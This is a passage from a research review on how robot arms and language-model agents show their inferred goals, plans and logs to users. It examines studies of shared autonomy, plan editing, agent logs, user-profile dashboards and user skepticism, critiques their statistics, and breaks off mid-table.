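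Chen and colleagues combine information and assistance even more closely, by changing how easily the arm moves. While the robot's confidence in the goal is below a threshold they set, it resists movement in every direction, but least in its preferred direction. At half the threshold, moving against that direction meets three times the resistance of moving along it. Above the threshold, the robot also pulls the arm in its preferred direction.

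This method improved task performance and agreement between operator and robot, compared with ordinary shared autonomy, in studies covering three scenarios and two ways of controlling the arm. Operators may have agreed with the robot more because they could feel which goal it had inferred, or because it was easier to move in the direction the robot pulled, and the robot would pull just as firmly towards a wrongly inferred goal.

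## Experiments on how much to show and through which sense

Most of the studies above compared one display with none. Each team built its own display for its own controller, so a designer can't tell from their results whether to show one goal or the whole belief, or whether operators should see, hear or feel it. Belsare and colleagues tested four displays while keeping the controller and everything else the same.

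### Four displays on one controller

Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with an Xbox controller in two tasks. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, six objects cluttered the table, and participants had to recycle three of them in a set order: a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can.

Everyone did each task under six conditions, in random order. In one they steered without help, and in another the robot assisted them without showing its guess. The other four conditions added a display to the same assistance.

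| Display | What the operator saw or heard |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse visual | A box around the most likely object, on a tablet |
| Rich visual | A box around every object, with its name and confidence score, coloured from red (low) to green (high) |
| Sparse speech | The name of the most likely object, spoken only when the guess changed |
| Rich speech | The name and confidence score of every object above 40% |

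After each grasp, the displays gave the same kind of information about where the robot expected to put the object down.

In both tasks, all four displays significantly increased the share of time the robot's guess was right and significantly reduced how often the guess switched. The four did not differ significantly from one another. The two visual displays reduced switching most, so a larger study might find a modest advantage for vision. A single box was enough to improve both measures, and adding every alternative and its score brought no further detectable gain.

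Reported trust improved less consistently. Only the single box in the sorting task raised it significantly, from an average of 4.56 out of 7 without a display to 5.52. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task as well as the display. The evidence for this is thin, because the same box raised the average rating almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, though not significantly. The significant result is also fragile, because its p-value of .033 is corrected only for the four displays tested in that task. Correcting for all eight comparisons across both tasks would raise it to about .066.

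After finishing both tasks, participants said that visual displays helped them understand the robot's plan more than speech did, and that they trusted the robot more when it used visual displays (p = .001 for both). None of these ratings separates moments when the robot was right from moments when it was wrong, so they measure how much participants said they trusted the robot, but not whether that trust was calibrated.

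### What a switch in the guess measures

Belsare and colleagues use switches as a proxy for corrective inputs. They argue that because the controller and the scene stayed the same, any difference in switching must come from how people moved the joystick. But people can move the joystick differently without making fewer corrections.

The controller comes from Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*. In that version, each object gets a score, and the robot guesses the object with the highest one:

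confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × exp(−distance)

Agreement is 1 if the operator pushes at full strength directly towards the object, and −1 if they push directly away from it. Distance is measured from the gripper to the object.

Suppose the operator wants a can that stands 20 cm behind a bottle, and pushes steadily towards it from 50 cm away. With distances in metres, the bottle scores 0.82 and the can 0.72 at the start, so the robot guesses the bottle. Once the gripper is 10 cm past the bottle, the bottle scores 0.33 and the can 0.93, and the guess has switched to the can. This would count as a corrective input in the study, even though the operator never changed course. Letting go of the joystick can also cause a switch, because the formula then depends only on distance and the robot guesses the nearest object.

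The number of switches also doesn't measure how hard each correction was. An operator who fights the arm for five seconds before the guess changes adds one switch, and so does an operator who changes it with a tap. A display might even increase the count by prompting people to fix wrong guesses they would otherwise have ignored.

With the displays, there were fewer switches and the guess was right more of the time. This suggests that the displays helped people get the robot to the right goal and keep it there, rather than leading them to leave wrong guesses alone. People may have noticed mistakes sooner, or steered in ways that caused fewer mistakes. The researchers recorded all joystick input, so they could tell these explanations apart by measuring the time from each wrong guess to the first push against it.

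Participants also knew which condition they were in, whereas the 18 people in the 2025 study did not. Experimenters can't hide a display from the person using it, but telling people they are about to get feedback may lead them to expect an improvement. That expectation is a bigger concern for the trust ratings than for the measurements of the robot's guess.

### Clutter on the screen and in the ear

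The clearest evidence that a display can show too much comes from what people chose. After each task, participants picked the condition they preferred.

| Condition | Shelving | Sorting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering without help | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse speech | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |

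In each task, 22 of the 25 people chose a condition with a display. For shelving, most wanted the boxes, names and scores, but for sorting they tended to want a single box. One participant liked the scores in the shelving task because they helped explain the robot's thinking, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

Belsare and colleagues tested whether preferences within each task differed from an even spread, but did not test whether preferences changed between tasks. Thirteen people preferred the rich visual display for shelving and four preferred it for sorting. A paired test of this drop would give a p-value below .05, however many people chose the display both times. The rise for the single box, from six people to twelve, is less certain. Its p-value would be between .03 and .24, depending on how many people chose it both times.

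The tasks differed in more than clutter, since sorting also had a fixed order and three bins. The paper describes randomizing the order of the conditions but not of the tasks. If everyone did the shelving first, some people may have stopped needing the scores because they had learned how the robot behaved. The rich visual display did not perform significantly worse than the single box in the sorting task either, so the drawbacks of clutter appeared in people's preferences and comments but not in how well they guided the robot.

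Rich speech is also slow. One example in the paper, which gives 60% for a bottle and 40% for a cup, is 21 words long and takes about eight seconds to say at 150 words a minute. An arm moving at 5 cm a second, the speed in the 2025 study, would travel about 40 cm in that time, and the system's guess might have changed before the sentence ended. Operators can choose when to look at a screen but not when the system speaks. One participant found the speech so distracting that they could not concentrate on the task at all.

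A few people preferred sparse speech because they could keep their eyes on the arm instead of looking back and forth between it and the tablet. Belsare and colleagues recommend limiting speech to brief announcements of important changes.

### Prompts for someone who is looking elsewhere

Participants in those tasks could give the robot their full attention. Mullen and colleagues gave people a second task, because someone operating a helpful robot might want to do something else while it works. Ten participants used a joystick to teach a robot arm its goal while playing a game that required keeping a mouse pointer on a moving target. The game's screen stood at right angles to the robot, so participants couldn't watch both at once.

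The team compared two ways of showing the robot's belief and two ways of calling for help.

| Condition | Where the belief appeared | How the robot asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | Beside the game | Text beside the game |
| Augmented reality | Over the real scene, in a HoloLens headset | It did not |
| Wristband | Nowhere | A squeeze and vibrations |
| Augmented reality and wristband | Over the real scene | A squeeze and vibrations |

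The headset drew a path to each likely goal. Each path turned from grey to bright orange as the robot's belief in that goal rose, and faded out as that belief fell.

A wristband that buzzed whenever the robot was unsure would interrupt people needlessly. Early in a reach, the robot can often make progress without knowing exactly which goal the user wants. Mullen and colleagues therefore calculate how much the robot's next move could cost, given its belief:

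expected loss = sum over all goals of belief × (value of the best move for that goal − value of the robot's move for that goal)

The value of a move is the negative of the squared distance remaining to the goal after it. The robot's own move is the best compromise between the goals it treats as likely. If the expected loss exceeds a threshold, the wristband prompts the user.

We can apply this to the earlier example, where the hand starts at (0, 0), the fork is at (3, 4), the spoon is at (−3, 4), and each move is one unit long.

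| Position of the hand | Belief in the fork | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| (0, 3) | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| (0, 3) | 0.9 | 1.1 |

With a threshold of 3, the robot does not prompt the user at the start, when moving straight ahead brings the hand closer to both objects. It prompts when the hand is nearly level with them and reaching one requires almost the opposite move from reaching the other. The rule is good at finding moments when the robot needs to ask, but it gives no warning when the robot is confident and wrong. For example, if the robot is 90% sure that the user wants the fork, it does not prompt even if the user wants the spoon.

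The robot also chooses which prompt to give the user through the wristband's six small motors. Alternating the motors at the top and bottom of the wrist prompts the user to push up or down, and alternating the left and right ones prompts a push to either side. The robot picks the prompt with the highest *expected information gain*, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the goal.

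The fork and spoon lie at the same height, so someone who wants the fork is no more likely to answer "up" than someone who wants the spoon, and an up-or-down prompt has an expected gain of zero. With β set to 0.1, as in the experiment, the robot's model of the user predicts that someone who wants the fork will answer a left-or-right prompt at (0, 3) by pushing right with probability 0.77. A push to the right would raise the robot's belief in the fork from 0.50 to 0.77. The expected gain is 0.22 bits, where one bit would settle the choice between two equally likely goals. This calculation assumes the user will answer with one of the two suggested pushes, although in the experiment users could push in any direction.

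In each condition, participants used a robot to place a cup on a shelf, steer around an obstacle and put a bottle of glue on the correct shelf. They also repeated the glue task with a robot that lost track of the goal halfway through.

Across the tasks, people spent about as long steering the robot with the augmented reality headset alone as with the screen (p = .55) or the wristband alone (p = .93). The researchers had expected the headset to minimise this time, since it showed people when the robot had understood. Combining the headset with the wristband cut the time significantly compared with all three other conditions, probably because the wristband's prompts brought people back when the robot needed them and the headset showed them when they could stop.

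People scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband, with or without the headset. They scored lower with the screen, even though its alerts appeared beside the game. A squeeze on the wrist may be harder to miss than text, or people may have kept reading the belief on the screen instead of playing.

Mullen and colleagues also report that the combination gave the highest "teaching efficiency", which is the robot's final belief in the correct goal divided by the time the user spent steering. A user can score higher on this measure by stopping too soon. For example, a user who brings the belief to 0.9 in ten seconds scores 0.09 per second, while one who stops at 0.6 after five seconds scores 0.12. The shorter steering times and higher game scores are easier to interpret.

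Several participants disliked wearing the headset for long, which may have hurt the results for augmented reality. Since the screen did about as well as the headset without prompts, the researchers suggest that a well-placed screen and a wristband might match their best condition. They did not test this combination, which would also be cheaper and more comfortable.

A study by Vreugdenhil and colleagues also supports combining the senses. According to *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022), which cites the study, people accepted assistance more readily when they could see it as well as feel it.

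Touch can also give people continuous information while their hands are on the robot. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), people taught a robot arm by guiding it by hand, while a touch display wrapped around the arm conveyed how uncertain the robot was. Compared with people who saw the same information on a monitor, they spent less time teaching, concentrated more on the parts the robot was unsure about and improved its understanding more. The display did not convey which goal the robot had inferred.

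### Forces that inform and forces that push

A control device can also push back against the operator's hand. *Communicating Robot Goals via Haptic Feedback in Manipulation Tasks* (2020) proposed using such forces to convey the goal a robot arm had predicted, and gave a proof-of-concept demonstration. In the larger experiments since then, the information a force gives people has been hard to separate from what it makes them do.

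In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) had 12 people fly a simulated drone between trees to photograph four targets. Participants steered with a stylus that could exert force on the hand. A safety controller continuously calculated the safe command closest to the user's own. The conditions varied whether the drone followed the user's command or the safe one, and whether the stylus pushed towards the safe command. The push was proportional to the difference between the two commands.

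| Drone obeys | Force on the hand | Crashes in 48 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | No | 26 |
| The user | Yes | 8 |
| The safety controller | No | 0 |
| The safety controller | Yes | 0 |

The researchers measured disagreement as the size of the difference between the user's command and the safe one, divided by flight time. When the safety controller could override the user, disagreement was significantly lower with force feedback than without it. Participants also ranked the combination of force feedback and override first overall.

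The force could have lowered disagreement without helping people understand the controller better. The position of the stylus determines the user's command, and the force moves the stylus towards the safe command, so even someone who held it loosely and paid no attention would appear to agree more. The paper reports no significant difference between conditions in participants' ratings of how well the drone's motion matched what they had intended.

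The measure also covers only flights that ended without a crash. Its degrees of freedom match 10 people instead of 12, probably because two never completed a flight in one of the conditions. The force indicated how far a person's command was from a safe one and did not represent an inferred goal. A controller that wrongly inferred the fork as the goal could use the same method to push the operator's hand towards it.

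Chen and colleagues did infer goals, and they measured disagreement differently. They compared their guidance field, which makes the arm move more easily in the robot's preferred direction, with unassisted steering and ordinary shared autonomy. Twelve people, nine of whom had a background in robotics, used each method to pick up stationery from a desk, with an Xbox controller and with a stylus like the one used to fly the drone.

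Disagreement was one minus the average cosine of the angle between the person's command and the robot's. It is 0 when the commands point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A gentle push counts the same as a hard one, unlike in the drone study.

People kept the same goal throughout in one scenario, switched once in another, and went back and forth between goals in the third. Ordinary shared autonomy did not notably reduce disagreement compared with steering unaided, and it increased disagreement when people went back and forth. Disagreement was significantly lower with the guidance field than with either alternative, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it.

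Chen and colleagues conclude that assistance without communication can make misunderstandings worse when people change their minds. The experiment supports this only loosely, because participants switched goals when they heard an audio prompt and never had to be undecided. A robot that is slow to update its estimate of the goal will also be wrong just after a person switches, whether or not the person can tell what it has inferred.

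The results with the Xbox controller avoid one problem in the drone study. The thumbstick cannot push back, so it can't have lowered disagreement by moving the operator's thumb. Operators could only see the arm move sluggishly in some directions and readily in others. But the field still pulled the arm once the robot was confident, which may have left operators with less to correct. Experimenters could test how much the information contributed by drawing the field on a screen while leaving the arm's response unchanged.

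The questionnaire's design favoured the guidance field. It asked, for example, whether people could perceive and understand the robot's cues, but neither of the other methods was built to give any. People also finished sooner with the field than with ordinary shared autonomy, which is more convincing evidence that it helped.

### Why a goal marker was enough in one study and not in another

In the 2026 study, the single box improved how well people guided the robot. In Brooks and Szafir's 2020 study, a sphere around the inferred goal had no significant effect on how much people let the robot act, or on how predictable they found it, unless the display also included the planned path. A designer could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a goal marker is useful without the path, depending on which study they read.

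The studies measured different outcomes, so both results could be right. Belsare and colleagues measured the robot's guess, which an operator can use a box to steer while keeping a hand on the joystick. Brooks and Szafir measured whether people took their hands off the controls. Someone may need to know only the goal to correct the robot, but also want to know the path before letting it move alone.

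Sample size may also explain part of the difference. Belsare and colleagues compared each of 25 people with themselves, which removes differences in skill between participants. Brooks and Szafir compared separate groups of about nine. Their published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the sphere's effect on acceptance from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 23. Their result is therefore consistent with the goal marker having no effect, or having almost as much effect as showing the goal and path together, which raised acceptance by 25 points.

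The controllers differed in a way that would make showing the path more useful in the 2020 study than in the 2025 one. Brooks and Szafir's robot followed demonstrated grasps, each made of two or three points that the gripper had to pass through, so knowing the object did not tell the operator how the arm would get there. The controller in the 2025 paper always steps straight towards the inferred object. An operator who sees a box around the can already knows roughly where the arm will try to go, so drawing the path would add little.

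Operators could also learn more from one marker than from the other. The 2020 sphere marked one of four widely spaced objects, and only after that object's probability had passed 50%. The 2026 box always marked the leading guess, even when the robot's confidence was low, and the objects in the sorting task stood close together. With the box, an operator could notice a wrong guess and respond before the arm had moved far.

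In the 2026 study, all the displays used the same controller, so differences in assistance can't explain why the box helped. People also didn't need to see the alternatives and their scores for the robot's guess to improve. But none of the displays drew a path, so we don't know whether one would have helped further. The two studies differed in their outcomes, group sizes, paths, layouts and markers, so we can't tell from the published results how much each difference mattered.

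Belsare and colleagues could test one explanation with their existing joystick records by calculating how much of each task people spent with their hands off the controls. If the box increased that share, the difference in outcomes would not explain the disagreement between the studies. Testing the role of the path would take a new experiment, in which the same people use an arm that sometimes goes straight to its goal and sometimes takes a detour. They would do both with and without the path displayed. If the box was sufficient because the path was straight, displaying the path should help mainly on the detours.

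## Studies of language-model agents that state their plan or interpretation

A software agent built on a language model can tell its user how it has interpreted a request before it acts, when the user can correct it with one sentence. The user can't infer the agent's goal from its movement through space, as they might with a robot arm. If we ask an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would be cheaper than daily tickets, for example, it opens a browser, reads pages, clicks buttons and returns a figure.

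### What an agent can show

Four kinds of display take the place of motion and goal markers.

| Display | What it reveals | When | What the user can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restated request | How the agent understood the request | Before it acts | The interpretation |
| Editable plan | The steps it means to take | Before it acts, and sometimes during | The steps |
| Log of actions | What it has done, often with screenshots | During the task and afterwards | The next action, or whether to accept the result |
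| Inferred profile or goals | What the system has concluded about the user | Across many requests | The entries |

The aquarium question comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The question concerns a family of two adults and two small children who plan four visits a year. The aquarium's website shows separate prices for Washington residents if the visitor ticks a box. The agent left the box unticked, which assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

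A restated request would have exposed this assumption only if it mentioned where the family lived. A plan with the step "look up ticket prices" would have looked right with or without the assumption. The log contained the evidence, but only as an unticked box in one of many screenshots. If the system kept a profile of the user, a panel displaying it could have shown that the system treated the user as an out-of-state visitor.

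Discussions of transparency often pool evidence about stated goals, stated plans and explanations of answers, although each gives the user something different to judge. A user can agree with the goal and reject the plan, and a sound plan can still end in a wrong answer. An explanation that arrives with the answer comes too late to steer the agent, and mainly helps the user decide whether to accept the result. (Whether the stated reasoning matches what the model actually did is a separate problem.)

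Most of the controlled evidence concerns plans and logs, though some systems also show their interpretation of a request. *Inkitiate* (2026) describes S-PRISM, which interprets a user's interactions with a report as requests to revise it, shows each interpretation in a bubble and highlights what it changed. But none of the experiments below compares an agent that restates the request with the same agent working silently, which would be the closest equivalent of switching a robot's goal marker on and off.

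### Editing the plan and approving each step

In the largest experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early model. The agent worked on six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer.

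About half the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. Within each group, about half also reviewed every action before the agent took it, and could give feedback or choose a different action. Even participants who couldn't edit the plan were asked whether they trusted it, so the experiment tests the effect of editing a plan, not of seeing one.

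Three of the six plans had faults. A person's trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with full marks for quality or distrusted one with lower marks. Calibration averaged 0.50 when people could edit the plan and 0.50 or 0.51 when they couldn't.

Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would also have scored 0.50, and most people came close to doing that. The published figures imply that participants who could not edit trusted the faulty plans as often as the sound ones, about 87% of the time. The faulty plans were all in the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, where we might have expected more caution.

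But some of this trust was more reasonable than the score suggests, because the quality of a plan was a poor guide to the result. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake because it got only three marks out of five, yet the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trusting the trip plan counted as good judgement because it got full marks, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time, since it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

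The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it left one out. Without editing, nobody got a correct result, but between 80% and 89% of people trusted the plan. It mentioned everything the user had asked for, so it looked faithful to the request. People could spot the fault only if they remembered from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions.

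Editing helped a little here, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also damaged the three sound plans, whose average quality fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the agent got the right result for 89% to 95% of people who left the plan alone, and for 75% to 82% of those who could edit it. Of the 121 people with editing tools, 104 changed at least one plan, perhaps partly because having the tools made them think they should.

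Reviewing each action clearly improved results only for the trip, where correct results rose from 6% to 23% without plan editing and from 3% to 22% with it. During the review, people could compare the itinerary the agent had picked with the one they had asked for. Across all six tasks, between 47% and 56% of results were correct, with no significant difference between the groups.

People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those who took part at either stage were less confident about that stage, but their calibration did not improve. One participant found the planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

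### Steering plans through a long session

People who work with a plan for longer might learn where it tends to go wrong. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed 13 people at an industry research lab as they repaired plans drawn as graphs. Each box was a step for one of four agents, which specialised in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Lines between the boxes showed which results each step needed.

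Participants could edit the graph by hand, describe a change in words, or run a single step and inspect its result. In one of the two versions they tried, they could also direct a comment at selected steps or have a language model merge or split steps. Each participant worked through eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average, in a session of 70 to 171 minutes.

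Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect and tidy the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. The extra tools did not lead to better answers. People got 71% of answers right with the basic version and 63% with the version that had the extra tools, a difference of four answers out of 52.

Participants sent 178 written messages about the plans. In 169, they told the system what to change, for example to split a step in two. The other nine described what was wrong. Someone who asks for a step to be split has presumably seen a problem with it, but the instruction gives the system less to learn from than a description of the problem would. If the agent has misunderstood the question, "split this step" fixes one plan but leaves the misunderstanding in place for the next.

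The paper reports that trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7, but the two figures come from different questions. Before the session, participants rated whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether they had trusted the system to merge and split steps appropriately. A person could doubt the accuracy of language models and still trust the system to merge and split steps, so the figures don't show that anyone's trust increased.

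The researchers also noticed that participants checked less as a visit went on. Early on, participants often recalculated results or inspected the output of individual steps, but in the second half they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which would be a serious problem for any display that relies on people reading it. However, the paper doesn't report how many checks participants made early and late, and they may have checked less because they had learned which steps needed checking.

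The planner also has to carry out the user's correction properly. To test this, He, Kim and colleagues introduced known errors into 1,150 plans, gave the planner machine-written instructions for repairing them and compared the results with the originals. They also ran the repaired plans for arithmetic problems. When the planner rewrote the whole plan, 84% of these gave the right answer. When it was given only the selected steps to rewrite, the other steps stayed unchanged, but only about 55% of the plans gave the right answer. Giving it the whole plan as context while it rewrote the selected steps raised this to about 66%. A user who finds the fault and selects exactly the right steps may therefore still not get it fixed.

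Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Out of 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 that were faulty or unusable, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Someone reviewing the newer model's plans would have less to correct but also less reason to keep looking for faults. The faults were mostly technical, such as steps with the wrong connections. A well-made plan that answers a question the user didn't ask would pass this kind of test.

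### Checking what the agent did

In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which included the aquarium task, most participants said they would rather do something else while the agent worked and review the result later. They then had to rely on the log, which they found long and repetitive.

Participants also missed the agent's errors. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer.

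A second study, also with 12 people, compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a *specification*, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, the assumptions could include where the family lives. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between formats, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the errors were to find.

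People often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This may also have happened with the currency plan, whose steps looked sensible even though a transaction was missing. A summary of the process leaves out the details where errors like the estimated child's price occur.

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the log alone and four with the new design. Two answers in each set of four were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

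| | Log alone | Log with specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence on accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the specification, overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but people caught no more errors. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. They seem to have found errors faster, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

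The change in confidence is more worrying. With the log alone, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That doubt could have prompted them to check again if the decision had mattered. With the specification, they were about equally confident either way. This finding rests on only 11 wrong acceptances in each condition, and the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes zero, so it needs a larger study.

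One likely cause is the row of green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but based them on the agent's log, so a requirement got a tick whenever the log recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves. This may have made accuracy more similar between the two designs, and people would probably put less effort into everyday errands.

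Some participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions and wanted to change them and have the agent act on the changes. The study design didn't allow this because the tasks were already over. Showing the list of assumptions before or during the task would make it more like a restatement of the user's request.

### Profiles of the user

An assistant also infers traits of the user, and these inferences can affect its answers without appearing in any plan. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an early display of such inferences. Simple classifiers estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of the language model Llama 2. A panel beside the chat showed each estimate with a confidence score. Users could also set a value themselves, which changed the model's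 internal state and therefore its answers.

Nineteen people used the system to ask for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

The panel could be useful even when it was wrong about the user. One man received suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the system had taken him for a woman. This explained the suggestions well, and he could correct the error. In another test, a participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then set the socioeconomic status to low. The assistant shortened the trip to eight days, which the researchers hadn't expected.

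Ten participants said that their trust depended on whether the profile was accurate. This resembles calibrated trust, but the experiment did not measure whether people relied more on good answers than on bad ones. Some participants trusted the system less after seeing more. Three got more detailed answers after they set their gender to male, and one woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile. Five people were uncomfortable seeing the system's estimates of them, and seven worried about privacy, although some preferred a visible profile to a hidden one.

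These results concern the user's profile, not their goal. Knowing a user's age and gender may help an assistant guess what they want to wear, but the assistant can still give advice for the wrong kind of party even after the user has corrected every entry in the panel.

### Correcting an inferred goal

Newer systems infer the user's goals themselves. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of tools for creative work with AI, observes that systems can infer intent from a user's behaviour but rarely keep the result in a form the user can inspect and revise. It proposes that users correct the interpretation, so that the correction carries over to later outputs, instead of repairing each output in turn. The participants who told a planner to split a step were repairing an output.

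*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, a system that comes close to this proposal. Tempo takes screenshots while a person uses a computer and groups the content into actions, then broader activities, then long-term goals. For example, researching a footballer after chatting about a match is an action, and keeping up ties with home while living abroad is a long-term goal. The person also answers 12 questions about their roles, routines and priorities before the recording starts.

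Tempo's users can rewrite, remove or merge goals, move activities between them, and trace a goal back to the evidence for it. One of the researchers found that Tempo had counted administrative messages as an effort to build a professional community. When the researcher removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to research and merged two goals into one.

A correction in Tempo is more binding than a push on a joystick, which later pushes can undo. Once a user rewrites a goal, the system must keep their wording and fit later inferences around it until they change it again. This prevents the same mistake from coming back, but users have to remember to update a goal they have given up.

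Fourteen people ran Tempo on their own computers for a week and then judged its conclusions in the laboratory. They rated 80% of the inferred goals as accurate. Tempo produced about five goals for each person, so roughly one goal per person was not rated accurate.

A simpler version, without the questionnaire or the intermediate levels, was almost as accurate, at 79%. The questionnaire made more difference to whether the goals reflected people's priorities. Participants rated 87% of goals positively on this point with their answers included and 73% without them. A system can correctly describe what someone has been doing and still be wrong about what matters to them, which only that person can confirm.

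Tempo also sometimes made confident errors because it inferred too much from people's questionnaire answers. "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer," one participant objected. Users can easily spot such a mistake when it appears on a screen, but they would find it hard to trace if it only influenced the system's suggestions.

Participants rated the editing experience higher when they could see the intermediate levels than when they saw each goal beside its raw screenshots. But the first view showed goals from the full system and the second showed goals from the simpler version, so participants may have preferred editing the first set partly because its goals were better. They also saw the goals only after the week of recording, so their corrections could not improve what Tempo inferred during that week.

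*ITO* (2026) applies a similar idea to web browsing. Its system, Ito, groups browser tabs by the purpose it infers, such as choosing headphones, and gives each group a name that users can inspect and correct. Participants in a diary study valued its support for purposes that lasted days or weeks. The paper does not compare Ito with asking users what they are doing, nor does it claim that inference is better. That comparison matters because users can state a goal in a few words, whereas checking an inferred goal takes attention every time it changes.

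Another approach is to show whether the assistant is keeping to a goal. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat program that lists the user's goals and marks whether each reply meets, ignores or contradicts them. Twenty people used a language model to write an article for two imaginary bosses, one who wanted conversational language and one who wanted formal language. Those who saw the marks reported spending less time and effort than those who didn't. But the researchers had entered the six main goals in advance, and both groups could see them. The benefit came from tracking known goals, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a goal the system had inferred wrongly.

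### How often people question an assistant in everyday use

Participants in all these studies knew that researchers were interested in how they reviewed the system's work. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied ordinary chatbot conversations, which users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute between 2023 and 2025. They paired each answer with the user's next message and had a language model label the user's message in each of the 489,283 pairs.

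In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those pairs. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels for checking and challenging, but nobody estimated how many cases the model missed.

Some conversations contained far more questioning than others. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had replies questioning the answer about 71% of the time or more. If every reply had the same 28.7% chance of questioning the answer, only about 3% of five-exchange conversations would reach that level. Conversations that began with a technical problem were more likely to be in the top tenth (14%) than those that began with a writing task (5%).

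People who questioned one answer were much more likely to question the next, but this was mostly because people were more sceptical throughout some conversations than others. Within a conversation, the estimated effect of questioning one answer on the chance of questioning the next ranged from slightly negative to an increase of about eight percentage points, depending on the method. This analysis doesn't test the observation by He, Kim and colleagues that people check less as they tire.

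The assistants often gave users little to check. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, or perhaps 21% after correcting for detection errors. Only 1.3% contained a web address. Such appeals to authority can make an answer sound well supported without helping users verify it.

Conversation records are limited evidence of trust because they don't show whether someone clicked on a source, looked the answer up elsewhere or privately doubted it. A user who checked carefully, found the answer correct and moved on looks the same as one who never checked. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether a rate of 28.7% is too low or too high. Some of the challenges may have been mistaken.

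The records also concern answers, and few users would have seen a stated goal or plan. The labels don't distinguish users who dispute a fact from users who were misunderstood. "No, the capital is Canberra" and "No, I meant the other Georgia" could both count as challenges, but only the second corrects the assistant's guess about what the user wants.

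## Evidence on displays that are wrong, uncertain or unfaithful

Suppose an operator who wants the spoon lets go of the joystick and the arm picks up the fork. If the screen showed "fork", the display was faithful to the robot's wrong guess, and the operator missed or ignored it. If the screen showed "spoon", the display was unfaithful because it did not match what was driving the arm, so the operator had no reason to object. Even when the robot is right, an operator who sees "spoon, 55%" may take over.

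These situations call for different responses, and experimenters need different measurements to study them.

| Situation | What the user should do | What a study should measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
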